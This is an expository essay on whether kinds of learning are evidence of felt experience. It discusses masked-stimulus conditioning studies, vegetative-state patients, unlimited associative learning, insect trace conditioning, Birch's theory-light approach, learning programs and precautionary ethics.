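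In studies of unconscious fear conditioning, experimenters often show a picture for a few hundredths of a second and then cover it with another image, called a mask. They pair one picture with an electric shock and show another without a shock. If the participant later sweats more at the picture paired with the shock but can't tell the two apart, the experimenters may conclude that the participant learned without awareness.

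The results are mixed. *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear-Conditioned Faces* lists several studies that found the effect and one that didn't, and notes that critics have blamed some positive results on poor control of what participants could see. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* reports that people sweated more and had wider pupils when shown masked pictures that had been paired with a shock, even though the pictures themselves weren't frightening.

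In a 2020 review, Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard assessed 41 studies of fear conditioning that tried to keep participants from noticing which stimulus predicted the shock. Better studies were less likely to report learning without awareness, and researchers seemed to have published positive results more readily than negative ones. Mertens and Engelhard found no convincing evidence that people learn to fear a stimulus without knowing what it predicts. Their review concerns whether participants knew which stimulus predicted the shock, so it doesn't rule out every effect of an unseen picture.

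The two kinds of unawareness are easy to confuse. In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, participants always saw the pictures clearly before they saw masked versions, so they knew which kind predicted the shock. Many then sweated more at masked pictures of that kind, although they didn't think they could identify them. They may have learned this fear while they could still see the pictures clearly. The experiment suggests that people can respond to a picture they can't identify, but it is weaker evidence that they can learn about one.

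### How weak tests create unconscious learning

Researchers often train a group of people, question them afterwards, and analyse those who seem to have been unaware. This method can appear to show unconscious learning even when none has occurred.

Suppose that 50 of 100 participants realise that a tone predicts a puff, and blink at 60% of the tones. The other 50 don't realise it, learn nothing, and blink during 12% of the tones simply because people blink. The questionnaire misses ten of those who know the rule, perhaps because they misread a question or lacked confidence. The experimenter therefore counts 60 people as unaware, and their average rate of blinking is

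(10 × 60% + 50 × 12%) / 60 = 20%.

This is well above the 12% expected from people who have learned nothing, but all the learning was by the ten people whose awareness the questionnaire missed. The result therefore doesn't show that people can learn without awareness.

Testing more people doesn't help, because the test will miss the same proportion of aware people. A larger sample makes the error look more convincing, since the difference between 20% and 12% is then less likely to be due to chance. The experimenter needs a more sensitive test, or a way to estimate how many aware people the test misses.

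Choosing the people with the lowest scores also doesn't guarantee that they were unaware. Some of them probably scored low by bad luck and would do better on a second test, just as pupils with the lowest marks in one exam tend to do a little better in the next.

Another common mistake is to treat a failure to find awareness as proof that there was none. *How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention* gives an example from research on rewards. Participants reported seeing 59% of masked coins, which the paper describes as not significantly different from chance. But when there was no coin, they were correct 83% of the time, so they reported a coin on at most 17% of those trials. If they had seen nothing, they should have reported a coin equally often whether or not there was one. Many could probably detect the coins, though they may not have been able to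 tell a five-franc coin from a five-centime one.

Flexible analysis can add to the problem. *Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness* used masked faces, with a gap between face and shock. During training, participants did not expect a shock more after one face than after the other. The researchers' first test for learning found no difference in sweating either. They then examined whether the order of the faces had affected the result. There may be good reasons for this, but running more analyses after a negative result makes a false positive more likely.

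A questionnaire can also overstate awareness, because a participant who works out the rule only while reading the questions will count as aware, even though she may have learned before she knew the rule. Asking during training can reduce this problem, but the questions may reveal the rule.

### Choosing on the basis of masked cues

For operant conditioning, the main claim comes from *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), by Mathias Pessiglione and co-authors. Participants decided whether to take a gamble after seeing a masked symbol. Some symbols meant they would win money and others that they would lose it. The researchers reported that people learned to choose better, even though they couldn't tell the symbols apart in a separate test.

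Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also reported learning from masked symbols, but only when participants attended to the place where the symbol appeared. If they are right, people can learn from something they don't see as long as they are attending to its location.

More recent studies with stricter controls have not supported these findings. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) adjusted how long the symbols appeared for each participant and asked about awareness on every trial. They found evidence against learning from symbols that participants hadn't seen, which is a stronger result than failing to find evidence for it. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) then ran a registered replication, in which researchers commit to a method and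 analysis before collecting data, and again found evidence against unconscious learning.

A person's body might register mistakes even if her choices don't improve. Her heart usually slows down more after a mistake than after a correct decision, sometimes before she has worked out the rule. In another experiment, reported in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) found that this reaction depended on seeing the symbols.

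In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024), participants learned the rules from symbols they could see, but failed to apply them when the same symbols were masked. The study also replicated the earlier finding that people didn't learn new rules from masked symbols. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) found that masked symbols didn't even trigger responses that had become habits.

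This makes the original claim doubtful, but it doesn't show that learning requires consciousness. A picture shown for a few hundredths of a second before a mask may fail to affect learning because the signal is too weak, not because the person is unaware of it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a signal that is equally strong in the brain whether or not the person is aware of it.

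Unseen rewards also seem to affect behaviour in some other tasks. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes experiments in which people gripped a handle harder after a masked picture of a large sum of money than after one of a small sum. Former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them. But the experimenters had told the participants what to do, so these experiments don't show that unseen rewards could have taught them to do it. Unseen rewards may more easily make us try harder at a task than teach us which of two actions to choose.

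A severed spinal cord can learn to keep a leg up, but that task has little in common with learning from a symbol, which may require people to be aware of the symbol. The rat's leg already bends when it receives a shock, and training makes the bend last longer. A person in Skora's experiments has to connect an arbitrary symbol with a choice and with money that comes later. Grau and Joynes themselves doubt that the simplest forms of instrumental learning would meet Skinner's criteria for operant behaviour, which allow for many different actions and rewards. One kind of operant learning may therefore require awareness in people even if another happens without feeling.

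### Patients who show no sign of awareness

To test whether learning can happen without felt experience, we need learners who appear to have none. After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, but never respond in a way that suggests awareness. Doctors call this the vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness. Other patients occasionally follow an object with their eyes or obey a simple request, and doctors call them minimally conscious.

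In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues tested trace conditioning in both groups. A puff of air to the eye followed one tone after a gap, while another tone did not predict a puff. Some patients began to tense the muscles around the eye after the first tone, before the puff arrived. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* reports that how much patients learned was related to how much their cortex had wasted away, and was a good indicator of recovery.

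*The Trace Conditional Learning of the Noxious Stimulus in UWS Patients* gives Bekinschtein's own interpretation, that the patients may be partly conscious. He relied on earlier evidence that healthy people acquire trace conditioning only if they know the rule. If trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge, a patient who acquires it must have some conscious knowledge that the doctors have missed.

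*Fishnition*, a paper about consciousness in fish, draws the opposite conclusion from the same result. If patients in a vegetative state aren't conscious, their learning shows that trace conditioning doesn't require consciousness.

Both arguments are valid, and the experiment can't settle which is right. It shows that three claims can't all be true: that trace conditioning requires consciousness, that these patients acquired it, and that they weren't conscious. A reader who accepts the second claim has to reject one of the others for reasons other than the patients' eyelid responses.

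In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman whom doctors considered vegetative to imagine playing tennis. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy people given the same instruction. Doctors can therefore miss consciousness in patients who can't move. This is a reason to doubt the diagnosis of Bekinschtein's patients, although it doesn't show that they were conscious.

The link between learning and later recovery does not settle whether patients were conscious when they learned. A patient who learned and later recovered may have been conscious at the time, or he may have had less brain damage, which both let him learn and gave him a better chance of regaining consciousness.

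We might also doubt that trace conditioning requires consciousness in these patients, even if it requires awareness of the rule in healthy people. Clark and Squire compared people who had noticed a rule with people who hadn't, but everyone in both groups was conscious, so their results don't directly show what an unconscious brain can learn.

Anaesthesia might offer a better test. In the 2009 study, people under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn, which fits Bekinschtein's interpretation. But *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* cites other reports of trace conditioning under anaesthesia and during sleep. Sleep is a poor example, because a sleeper may feel a good deal while dreaming. Anaesthesia is better, but many anaesthetics also impair memory, so a patient who wakes up and says she felt nothing may have felt something and forgotten it.

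## Are some kinds of learning better evidence of experience than others?

If a spinal cord cut off from the brain feels nothing, a rat's leg can learn to stay raised without anyone feeling the shocks. That would make the simplest operant learning poor evidence of experience. Other kinds of learning could still be good evidence, and several researchers have proposed particular kinds as markers of experience.

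### How much a behaviour can tell us

A behaviour is evidence of felt experience only to the extent that it is more likely with felt experience than without it. Imagine 1,000 species, of which 100 feel, so that a species picked at random has a 10% chance of feeling. Suppose 90 of the 100 species that feel can learn to avoid a place where they were injured, but so can 540 of the 900 that feel nothing. Of the 630 species that can learn this, 90 feel, so finding that a species can learn it raises the chance that it feels from 10% to about 14%.

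Now suppose that 90 of the species that feel can learn a more difficult task, but only 45 of the others can. The chance that any one of these 135 species feels is about 67%. The species that feel do equally well at both tasks, but the difficult task is much better evidence because species that feel nothing rarely learn it.

We can do the same calculation with any numbers by using odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if it feels / probability if it doesn't).

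A chance of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The easy task multiplies these odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The difficult task multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, which gives odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

Nobody has measured these probabilities. Like Romanes and Loeb, we have no animals that we already know feel nothing. The closest substitute is to compare how people respond to a picture they consciously see and to one they don't, but these people are conscious in both cases.

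Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, thinks evidence should do more than raise a probability. If evidence raises the probability that an animal feels anything from 10% to 14%, we should still believe that it probably feels nothing. He also wants an explanatory connection between the evidence and the conclusion. For example, a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills is almost certain not to become pregnant, but the pills do not explain why he doesn't.

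The pill example doesn't count against the calculation with the 1,000 species, because the pills don't change the man's chance of pregnancy. Gottlieb's demand is still useful. Since we can't count unfeeling animals, an explanation of how feeling helps with a task may be our only reason to think that unfeeling animals would rarely manage it.

### Unlimited associative learning

The best-developed proposal comes from the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka. They agree with the critics that much learning is not evidence of consciousness, but propose that an open-ended kind, unlimited associative learning (UAL), is. Bronfman and colleagues describe the number of associations an animal can form through UAL as "practically limitless". *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) lists five features that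 distinguish UAL from more limited learning.

Suppose a young bird catches a wasp and gets stung. A bird with UAL can learn to avoid a compound stimulus, such as yellow and black stripes together with a buzz, without coming to avoid everything yellow. The pattern can be new to the bird, so it doesn't need an inherited fear of wasps. Once it fears wasps, it can learn through second-order conditioning to be wary of the rotting fruit that attracts them, even if nothing has ever stung it there. It can also use trace conditioning to connect a buzz that has stopped with a sting that comes a moment later. It can quickly change the value it gives to something, and will return to the fruit once the wasps have gone.

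Ginsburg and Jablonka modelled their argument on research into the origin of life. Biologists don't agree on what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism and reproduction, that together are enough for life. Unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on an unlimited number of different kinds of variation, as DNA does, seems to require all of these capacities. It can therefore serve as a sign that life has fully evolved. Birch and colleagues call this kind of sign a transition marker.

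They make a similar list for consciousness, with eight "hallmarks", and argue that UAL requires every one.

| Hallmark | What it involves | Why UAL might require it |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility | Information from the senses, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to many systems | To combine sights, sounds and smells |
| Binding | Perceiving a blue box, not just blueness and boxness | To form a compound stimulus |
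| Selective attention | Making some stimuli stand out | To pick the stimulus out from the background |
| Intentionality | Representing the world and one's own body | To store links between stimuli |
| Integration over time | Holding information together for longer than a moment | To learn chains of events and actions |
| Evaluation | Treating some things as good and others as bad | To learn from rewards and punishments |
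| Agency and embodiment | Controlling a body | To choose actions and learn what they do |
| Distinction between self and other | Telling the effects of one's own movements from outside events | To avoid confusing the two |

If the eight hallmarks together are enough for felt experience in a living thing, and UAL requires all eight, then an animal with UAL has felt experience. Birch and colleagues don't claim that any hallmark is necessary for felt experience, so an animal without UAL might have it too.

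Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compound stimuli in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no direct test of all three together, such as second-order trace conditioning with a compound stimulus. The evidence for honeybees and fruit flies is similar but weaker. Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have unlimited associative learning (UAL), and that sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes don't. They are more tentative about which animals lack it, because researchers have not studied learning closely enough in many species of molluscs and worms. One mollusc, a pond snail, has shown second-order conditioning with tastes.

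The step from UAL to the hallmarks is weaker than it looks. Birch and colleagues mostly write that UAL requires "some basic form" of attention, binding and the rest, but the list seems sufficient for felt experience because we imagine these capacities as they are in people. A bee must somehow pick out a striped pattern from a meadow, but it may do so far more simply than we do, and eight very simple capacities might not be enough for felt experience.

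Birch himself makes a similar point in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) against applying theories of human consciousness directly to animals. He calls it the "dilemma of demandingness". A healthy human brain is enough for consciousness, but no other animal has one. If we relax the requirement until a bee meets it, we lose the evidence from people that meeting it is enough. *Learning and the biology of consciousness* accepts that the hallmarks were important in the evolution of consciousness but argues that UAL may have a more limited role.

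Birch and colleagues can reply that their proposal makes predictions. If UAL and consciousness go together, people shouldn't be able to perform UAL on a stimulus they don't consciously perceive, although they might learn something simpler about it. The same should be true in blindsight, where a patient with damage to the visual cortex reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field but can guess better than chance what is there. A patient who could perform UAL on objects in the blind area would be a serious problem for the theory.

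Skora's experiments on masked symbols are consistent with the prediction but only weakly support it. Her participants failed to learn even simple choices from symbols they couldn't see, so the results don't show that awareness separates limited from unlimited learning.

Some philosophers reject the whole list of hallmarks. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state, and none of the eight hallmarks requires this. *The Extra Ingredient*, a critical commentary by Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal, is named after this missing capacity. Birch and colleagues answer that nobody has given convincing evidence that the ingredient is needed. They may be right, but they present the list as one that researchers with different theories can all accept, and Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal don't accept it.

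*Consciousness*, a 2025 paper, lists benefits of unlimited associative learning (UAL), such as recalling a whole scene from part of it and making educated guesses in new conditions. It counts these as functions of consciousness, provided that UAL marks consciousness. The benefits explain why UAL might have evolved, but an animal that felt nothing would gain them too.

### Are plants at a disadvantage?

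In *On plants and principles*, Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo accuse this proposal of "zoocentrism", or taking animals as the standard. Birch and colleagues ask which *animals* are capable of UAL, and some of their tests involve looking for brain activity. Linson and colleagues think plants may have counterparts of many of the features and hallmarks.

A root may grow upwards through rich soil until it breaks the surface, where sunlight damages it, and then grow down instead. Linson and colleagues rightly put "learns" in quotation marks when they describe this, because the root may simply be responding to the light falling on it. To show that the root had changed the value it gave to the rich soil, an experimenter would have to let it meet the same soil again and find that it turned away before it reached the light.

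They also describe trees beneath a rainforest canopy that turn their leaves towards where patches of sunlight will fall, extrapolating from earlier patterns. The trees must retain something about the past to do this. But extrapolating a pattern of light is different from learning that a new signal predicts light, which the pea experiment was meant to demonstrate.

Their objection about speed is stronger. UAL requires an animal to revise its associations quickly, but it would be unfair to expect a tree that lives for centuries to revise them as quickly as an insect that lives for a day. An experimenter could address this by counting the chances to learn that each organism needs instead of the hours.

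In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) declined to add a rule excluding plants, but maintained that there is no positive evidence that plants are conscious. That seems fair. The theory applies to living organisms generally, so a plant that showed every capacity that makes up UAL would be as good a candidate for consciousness as a bee. But no experiment has yet established even simple association in a plant, and Linson and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to either accept or rule out UAL in plants.

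### Learning new actions for rewards

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt propose a simpler marker for feelings that are good or bad. As *Debunking a myth* explains, an animal shows it by learning a brand-new behaviour that uses its whole body, because of a reward or punishment. For example, a rat might learn to walk to a lever and press it for food. Feinberg and Mallatt regard this as two pieces of evidence for emotion, because the food first attracts the rat and the memory of it later motivates the rat to act. They conclude that all vertebrates, all arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives have such feelings, a slightly larger group than Ginsburg and Jablonka's.

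Proponents of this criterion require a new action of the whole body because a severed spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised, and they already believed that the cord isn't conscious. The requirement may be right, but because it was chosen to exclude the cord, the fact that it does so is no evidence that it can identify experience.

Feinberg and Mallatt could answer that the same three groups of animals also meet their separate criterion for conscious perception, which is that the organism builds detailed maps of its surroundings and its body from several senses. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two criteria had less in common. Learning complicated actions and building detailed maps both take a complex nervous system, so we should expect to find them in roughly the same animals whether or not those animals feel.

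The last feature of UAL suggests a more demanding test of learning from rewards. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar. In a different cage, the experimenter lets it eat the same sugar and then makes it ill. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses less, even though no sugar comes out during the test and pressing has never led to anything bad. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. The rat seems to be acting on the sugar's current value to it, instead of repeating an action that was once rewarded.

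This test avoids a problem that Linson and colleagues found in an example from Birch and colleagues, in which an animal has to revalue a food source when a predator moves in nearby. An animal that stays away might still value the food as much as before but have a fixed tendency to put safety first. There is no predator at the lever, so such a tendency can't explain why the rat stops pressing it.

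Devaluation is plausibly connected with feeling, because people who have been ill after eating something are often disgusted by it afterwards, which puts them off choosing it. But a computer program could also store a value for sugar, lower it, and choose a different action. To show that feeling is involved, we would need to know whether people can revalue something this quickly when they haven't consciously perceived it. Birch and colleagues predict that they can't.

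### Planning a detour

The jumping spiders that chose the right pole to reach their prey had never been in the apparatus before, so they couldn't have learned the route by trial and error. The bends in the poles forced them to take an indirect route to prey they could no longer see. *Debunking a myth* contrasts them with the nematode *C. elegans*, which finds bacteria by following tastes, smells and other cues. If the worm loses the trail, it searches thoroughly in a set pattern until it finds the trail again.

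The spider must therefore have kept some record of where things were. Feinberg and Mallatt assume that an organism experiences the maps it makes of its surroundings. They reason that such maps take energy to build, so an animal that builds them probably uses them as mental images to guide its movements. This is a good reason to think the spider uses its map, but using a map doesn't obviously require experiencing it.

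Blindsight gives some reason to doubt that having a map of the visual field is enough for experience. The midbrain contains such a map, as the cortex does, and Birch notes that the midbrain map is intact in people with blindsight. They can use some visual information from the blind area, yet they say they see nothing there. Feinberg and Mallatt might reply that a spider's simpler brain could do what our cortex does, so that losing a map in the cortex matters to us but would not matter to a spider. That is possible, but then having a map isn't enough, and we would also have to know which maps support experience.

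### Trace conditioning in insects

Trace conditioning is attractive as a test for experience in animals because they don't have to report anything. The argument for it comes from Clark and Squire's finding that people acquired it only if they could say how a tone and a puff of air were related. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish can do it, and perhaps some insects can too.

Birch describes an experiment in which honeybees learned that an odour predicted sugar about five seconds later. However, it is hard to be sure that a smell has completely gone, so the odour and the sugar might have overlapped. Visual signals largely avoid this problem because a light is easier to switch off, and Gottlieb cites a 2022 study in which fruit flies learned from visual signals with gaps of up to 20 seconds.

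Another of Birch's doubts about the honeybees is that there is no evidence they learned how long to wait, whereas Clark and Squire's participants learned *when* the puff would come and blinked at about the right time. He calls what the bees learned partial trace conditioning, and points out that only full trace conditioning, with a well-timed response, has been linked to awareness in people.

Bumblebees can judge time intervals, at least roughly. In a 2006 experiment, they received a second helping of sugar 6, 12 or 36 seconds after the first. On average, they first stuck out their tongues about a third of the way through the interval, and they stuck them out more often as the sugar became due. This isn't trace conditioning, because the signal was food rather than a neutral stimulus like a tone. Birch thinks the two experiments together make it worth testing whether bees are capable of full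 trace conditioning.

Even if some kinds of learning are better evidence of experience than others, learning to connect events separated in time might have a simple explanation. In a cell that habituates, a slowly disappearing inhibitor can carry the effect of one tap over to the next. Similarly, a nerve cell that stayed slightly active after a flash of light could connect the flash with sugar that came later, and the remaining activity could even roughly indicate how much time had passed. Humans may use awareness to make this kind of connection in trace conditioning, although flies can make it without awareness.

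### Looking for a cluster of abilities

Birch doesn't think any single ability can show whether an animal has conscious experience. His facilitation hypothesis is that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier than unconsciously perceiving it does. He thinks researchers should identify the abilities in this cluster through experiments on people, then look for them in other animals. He calls this approach "theory-light" because it assumes that consciousness helps with some kinds of thinking but leaves open what consciousness is.

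The three abilities he suggests starting with include trace conditioning and rapid reversal learning, in which an animal learns a rule and then quickly learns its opposite. In a 2018 study by Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea, people saw arrowheads and then had to say which side of a screen a target was on. The arrowheads influenced people's responses even when a mask hid the arrowheads. But when the experimenters reversed the relation between the arrowheads and the target, only people who could see the arrowheads adapted within 100 trials.

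Birch's remaining example is cross-modal learning, which links stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound. The evidence that awareness helps with this is mixed. In a 2018 experiment, people reportedly linked sounds with pictures when they were aware of neither. Birch replies that the experimenters excluded people who recognised the sound as a name, but may not have excluded those who consciously heard a noise without recognising it.

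Bees do fairly well on this list. They can reverse an association between a colour and nectar in far fewer than 100 trials, although honeybees seem to get worse over repeated reversals while bumblebees get better. Bumblebees that learned to look for sugar where a scent formed a cross later preferred visible crosses, and those trained with a circle of scent preferred visible circles. They must connect smell and sight, but the connection might be innate.

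A critic can reasonably imagine a bee doing all this without feeling anything, so Birch proposes also testing bees with masked stimuli, as experimenters do with people. If a mask stops a bee from linking stimuli across a gap in time, reversing a learned rule and connecting stimuli from different senses, but leaves simpler learning intact, the bee shows the same pattern as a person who doesn't see the stimulus. That pattern would also help answer the objection that a bee can't tell us whether the mask worked. When Birch wrote in 2020, he knew of no such evidence in bees.

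This would be much better evidence than a list of things that bees can do. But a mask also weakens the signal, and difficult learning may need a stronger signal than easy learning, whether or not the learner is conscious. Experimenters could check this by comparing a masked picture with a faint one that interferes equally with simple learning. If people can see the faint picture but not the masked one, and only the mask stops them reversing a rule, awareness explains the result better than signal strength does. Experimenters could then look for the same difference in bees.

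A cluster is also weaker evidence than it seems if its members share a cause. Suppose an animal has a 10% chance of feeling, and two abilities are each three times as likely in an animal that feels. If the abilities are otherwise unrelated, finding both raises the chance from 10% to 50%. But if every animal with one also has the other, finding both raises it only to 25%, the same as finding one. Birch and colleagues think that the parts of UAL share underlying mechanisms, so they can't treat each part as separate evidence. They need a reason to connect those mechanisms with feeling, and the masking experiments might provide one.

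Gottlieb objects that the approach depends on theories of consciousness more than Birch admits. As he reconstructs the case for trace conditioning, an animal can learn across the gap only if information about the signal is available to many systems in its brain at once, and this availability is the evidence of consciousness. That reasoning works if global workspace theory is true, since it says that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. On recurrent processing theory, however, consciousness depends on signals returning to earlier stages of visual processing, and wide availability comes later. Most higher-order theories would also deny that a fruit fly is conscious, however well it handled a 20-second gap, because it probably can't represent itself as having experiences.

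Birch could reply that doctors can use a symptom before they know how a disease produces it, so a correlation between awareness and trace conditioning in people is useful whichever theory is true. This is a good reply for other people and perhaps for other mammals. It is less convincing for fruit flies, because their brains are so different from ours that we need some idea of why awareness helps people before we can expect it to help flies. *Insect Consciousness* raises the related difficulty that if consciousness is the activity of certain brain structures, an insect without them isn't conscious, no matter how many tests it passes.

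### Programs that learn

Some critics of insect consciousness argue that we could build a robot to do whatever a bee does, and that we wouldn't think it was conscious. The same objection applies to UAL. A program could learn from new combinations of images and sounds, connect events separated in time, and quickly change the values it gave them, and it might do so with few of the eight hallmarks.

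Birch and colleagues reply by comparing a program with UAL to a computer virus. The virus copies a long string of digits that can vary without limit, so it has unlimited heredity, but nobody thinks this makes it alive. It exists only because living people wrote it. Similarly, the program would have UAL only because people designed it. UAL could still mark the origin of consciousness among living things, because it could not have appeared in a program before it appeared in an organism.

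This limits the marker to organisms, but the limit needs a better defence. The argument shows that the first learner of this kind was alive, but not that it was conscious. If engineers can produce open-ended learning without the hallmarks, perhaps evolution can too. Birch and colleagues would have to argue that nerve cells, or the way evolution works, make such learning much harder to produce without the hallmarks. Otherwise, the program is a reason to doubt that UAL requires the hallmarks even in animals.

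Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of, might count passing the test as evidence that the program feels. The strength of that evidence would depend on how likely the program was to pass if it felt nothing. An engineer who sets out to build a program that passes will probably succeed whether or not it feels anything, so the result should change our minds very little. We would learn more if the abilities appeared together in a program that nobody had designed to have them.

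Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have pointed out a further problem with programs trained on human data. A language model can learn from human writing to complain of pain, and is then likely to do so whether or not it feels any. The problem also affects tests of behaviour, because a model trained on stories in which people give up money to avoid pain may make the same choice by copying the pattern. An octopus that gives up food to avoid a shock hasn't learned from human writing, so imitation of people can't explain its choice.

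Training a program from scratch in a simulated world would remove this problem, although its designers might still have built in the abilities they were testing for. Patrick Butlin and colleagues instead suggest examining how a system works, looking for indicators taken from scientific theories of consciousness. A program can't pass such a check just by saying the right things. But the weight we give an indicator depends on how far we trust the theory behind it, a dependence that Birch's approach to animals tried to avoid.

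### Precaution without belief

A weak marker of experience can justify taking a precaution even if it doesn't justify believing that an animal feels. For example, if there is a 14% chance that a crab can suffer, a cook can reasonably stun it before boiling it, because stunning takes little effort and the pain of being boiled might be severe.

Declarations and reviews about animal consciousness increasingly take this view. *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) reports that the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness recognises a "realistic possibility" of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. *Cephalopod Behavior*, a 2022 review, says researchers still debate whether octopuses and squid are conscious, but calls precautions prudent. Birch also considers precautions prudent for animals that show even tentative evidence of the abilities he describes.

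But the marker may affect the decision less than it seems to. In the example, the chance that the crab feels was 10% before the experiment and 14% after it, so the experiment makes a difference only if the cook would stun the crab at 14% but not at 10%. A marker that raised the chance to 67% would justify much more demanding measures.

There also has to be some lower limit. If any possibility of feeling were enough to call for precautions, we would have to worry about the bacteria we kill when we boil water. Birch limits his proposal to animals for which there is some evidence of feeling, and asks for measures in proportion to the risk. In a commentary on plant sentience, Tiffin finds no firm grounds yet for thinking that plants feel, but adds that the ethical problems could be overcome if they did.

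Even for animals with better evidence of experience, it can be difficult to work out which precautions are proportionate. A cook deals with one crab at a time and can see what stunning it involves, but a farmer who sprays a field may kill many thousands of insects, and could lose much of the crop by not spraying. Birch thinks bees deserve some precaution, but admits that we have "no real grip" on what measures to protect their welfare would be proportionate.
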